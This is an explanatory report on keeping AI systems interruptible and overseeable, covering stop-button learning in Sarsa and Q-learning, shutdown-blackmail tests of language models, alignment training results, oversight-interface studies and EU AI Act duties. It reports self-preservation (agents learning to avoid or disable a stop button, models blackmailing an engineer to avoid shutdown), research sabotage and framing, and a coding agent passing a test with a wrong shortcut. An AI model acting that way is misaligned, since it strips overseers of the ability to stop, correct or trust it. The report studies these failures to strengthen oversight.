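The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets the weight of later rewards. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forces it. Q-learning instead uses the best action available, whatever the agent does next.

Suppose an agent's direct route passes through a state where its best action is worth 10, but an operator steps in there half the time and forces an action worth 0. A detour that avoids the state is worth 7. With no discounting and no reward for entering the state, the two algorithms value the direct route differently:

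| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the direct route | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | The higher of 10 and 0, which is 10 |
| Value of the detour | 7 | 7 |
| Route the agent learns to take | Detour | Direct |

With the same button, therefore, one agent learns to avoid interruption and the other does not. The detour might be harmless, but Sarsa would learn to disable the button just as readily if doing so subtracted 3 from the reward of 10 and so had the same value of 7.

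Suppose the operator adds the button late, when the Sarsa agent has already learned that the direct route is worth 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first interruption lowers the estimate to 9, and the next undisturbed trip raises it to 9.1. If interrupted and undisturbed trips keep alternating, the fifth interruption lowers the estimate below 7 and the agent switches to the detour. The operator no longer has a reason to press the button and may conclude that the agent has improved.

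Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing that one term, so that when an operator forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead. The change would take a programmer minutes before training starts. Making it after training takes more work, because an agent that has switched to the detour no longer updates its estimate of the direct route, and someone has to make it try that route again.

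### What the guarantee leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, when nobody interrupts it, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Meeting this definition can reduce the agent's reward. In the example, the Q-learning agent earns an average of 5 on the direct route, although the detour would give it 7. Its designers accept the lower reward so that it doesn't learn to avoid the operator.

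The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes. If every press worked, an agent that the operator always stopped in one state could never learn the value of its best action there. The chance that a press works must therefore start below 100% and rise towards it. Under one schedule proven sufficient, a press can still fail about one time in 14 after a million steps, which would be tolerable in a simulator but not for a robot at the edge of a cliff.

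An agent that acts as if nobody will stop it does not prepare to be stopped. A company that shuts its agents down at two o'clock every morning will want them to finish or save their work first. Orseau and Armstrong think such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Orseau and Armstrong's results apply only loosely to language models. They left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible, and developers mostly use methods of that family to train language models by reinforcement learning. Most deployed models also don't learn from each interruption, because their internal settings stay fixed during use. Such a model cannot learn to avoid a stop button added at that stage unless the developer later trains it on records of the interrupted work. Leaving those records out may not help, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so can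 introduce its own bias.

However, a language model can get around a shutdown without having experienced one. It may read about the plan in an email and work out how to prevent it. Changing one term in a learning rule does not deal with this, so developers have tried to train models to behave well in such situations.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces, where some took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. The training meant to keep Claude 4 from doing harm had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been good enough while people mostly chatted with the models, before they began using them as agents.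 The Army had likewise relied on Patriot's automatic mode for a job its designers had not planned for.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three types of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
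|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model explaining its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is surprising because the advice conversations look so unlike the tests. In the conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Most of the benefit depended on a data preparation step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

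Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits, where the advice-trained model did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a test therefore makes the test a less useful measure of whether people can rely on the model.

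Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models from one company, and they acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

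Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months later for another Anthropic team. He reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because a few methods can carry over well to particular tests while most attempts do not. But a company that relies on training needs to keep checking how its models behave in unfamiliar work.

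Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, between the initial training on general text and the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on the documents used earlier. An early stage can therefore change what a later one achieves. This doesn't establish that intervening earlier is better, because the researchers didn't compare the same documents at different stages.

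Late training can also work quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised and tested training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems had public benchmarks, so someone had already noticed and defined them. A developer could repeat such repairs as new problems appear in use, but the hospital that bought an agent could not.

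At best, this kind of training can produce a system that accepts correction. The person in charge still has to see what the agent is doing and judge it.

### Graders who could not stop grading

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when their job changes from performing a task to overseeing an AI that performs it. They ran workshops with four groups of three people, all with experience grading students in computer science or psychology. An AI system had already graded 82 answers to two exercises, and each participant had 20 minutes to check its work.

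That left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants still began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless. On reflection, they preferred to check selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where a mistake by the AI would make a student fail. One participant who focused on preventing unfair fails had a better experience than the others.

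Each of the four groups then designed an interface on paper. All the designs included ways to sort or group the answers, and two left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, because people would be tempted to go back to grading if every answer had a button beside it. Participants also wanted to understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something worthwhile, and discuss cases with colleagues. Faas and colleagues used these wishes and research on job design to draw up 12 points for designers to consider.

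The people who would use the interface helped design it, but the grading system was already finished, so this was only partial co-design. Several groups asked for confidence scores, for example, but the finished grader might not produce any, or might often give wrong grades high confidence scores. The workshops produced only paper designs, so nobody measured whether the designs would help an overseer catch more grading errors.

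### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Three of the same researchers later followed people who did this kind of work as part of their jobs. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) observed eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors read some of the conversations each week and commented on how the assistant had behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, collected four rounds of questionnaires and held workshops after six and 12 weeks.

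In the first workshop, six tutors described the work as repetitive, and seven said they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In response, the researchers added features in week nine that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would give shorter explanations and reveal less in its hints.

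Seven tutors valued the filter, and several liked sharing odd cases with colleagues. Most also felt more competent at the task by the end. But in the second workshop, all eight still said they did not know what their comments achieved. The interface could not solve this, because the lecturer had chosen not to let the comments change the assistant continuously until their quality was clear. Each tutor's work had therefore influenced the assistant only once.

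The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what the assistant should do. One tutor criticised the assistant for a behaviour in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Better displays can reveal such disagreements, but Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the provider has to decide what counts as good behaviour. In this report's terms, that decision belongs in the control concept, and they could have made it before the course began.

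The study supports learning from use, because six weeks of real work revealed problems that the researchers could partly fix within the same term. It is weaker evidence that the fixes worked, because there was no comparison group, the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and the researchers measured how the work felt, not how many mistakes the tutors found. The popular filter might even hide mistakes. If tutors choose the conversations that look interesting, nobody learns how often the assistant goes wrong in dull ones unless someone also reviews a random sample.

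### Right answers from the wrong method

The assistant's conversations were complete records of what it had done, but agents that use tools are harder to review. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. It divides oversight into what a person knows about the agent, what they can observe, what they can control, and whether they can intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that without the first three, a pause button is of little use because the person cannot tell when to press it.

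In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed the test. The laboratory discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached the answer.

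Suppose an agent calculates the average speed of three flies by taking the middle speed. If the flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, its answer of 10 is correct. If the fastest fly in the next experiment moves at 25 instead, the correct average is 13, but the agent still answers 10. A person who checked only the first answer would have approved a method that fails in the second experiment.

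Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that record at an ordinary speed takes about half an hour, so reading the records for 16 such questions would fill a working day. Monitoring the agents while they work is even harder, because the plan may change before the person has understood it.

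The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check for some tasks. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the movement of both and looked for lines that rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. The check missed other errors. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused them could put every label on the wrong frame while the plot still looked right.

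People can also guide an agent with instructions before it starts, but detailed ones take time to write. In the laboratory's tests, detailed instructions could hide what the agent couldn't do alone, because the scientists had already supplied the method. Sparse instructions left more of the method to the agent and exposed its mistaken assumptions, which is useful in a test but risky in real work.

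Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed gave more attention to intervention than to knowledge or observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They give no sample size, so their cases show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Still, their explanation is plausible and fits the coactive designers' complaint that operators have authority but little information to judge by. It also suggests that the easiest late additions may be the most prone to automation bias.

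One proposal is to let users click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. Like the drone's route planner, the agent would have to record its reasons as it works. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute, since its explanation may be coherent but wrong.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives this as one reason his team now concentrates on tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Developers can add such tools after training, but a company that only rents the model cannot.

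### How EU law divides the work

Passi and Singh want builders to make agents inspectable, and want the organisations deploying them to provide trained staff who have time and authority. The European Union's AI Act divides duties similarly for high-risk systems, such as software that grades students or screens job applicants. It calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

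Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows two kinds of oversight measure, and a system may have either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible. The deployer carries out the second kind around the finished system, but the provider still has to identify those measures before the sale. For example, a grading system might come with a built-in way to override a mark and instructions for the university to have a lecturer review every fail.

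Together, the measures must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 14, they should also be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

This division deals with one problem the tutors had, since a deployer can't appoint an overseer who lacks authority. It is less clear how a provider could anticipate everything a deployer will need. The fruit-fly researchers knew that each fly needed its own average, but the companies that built their coding agents could hardly have known this. Many coding agents also fall outside Article 14, because whether it applies depends on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts.

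These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments agreed that year, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including grading, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Most systems on the market by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption spares providers an expensive retrofit, but it also gives them a reason not to make substantial changes that would improve oversight.
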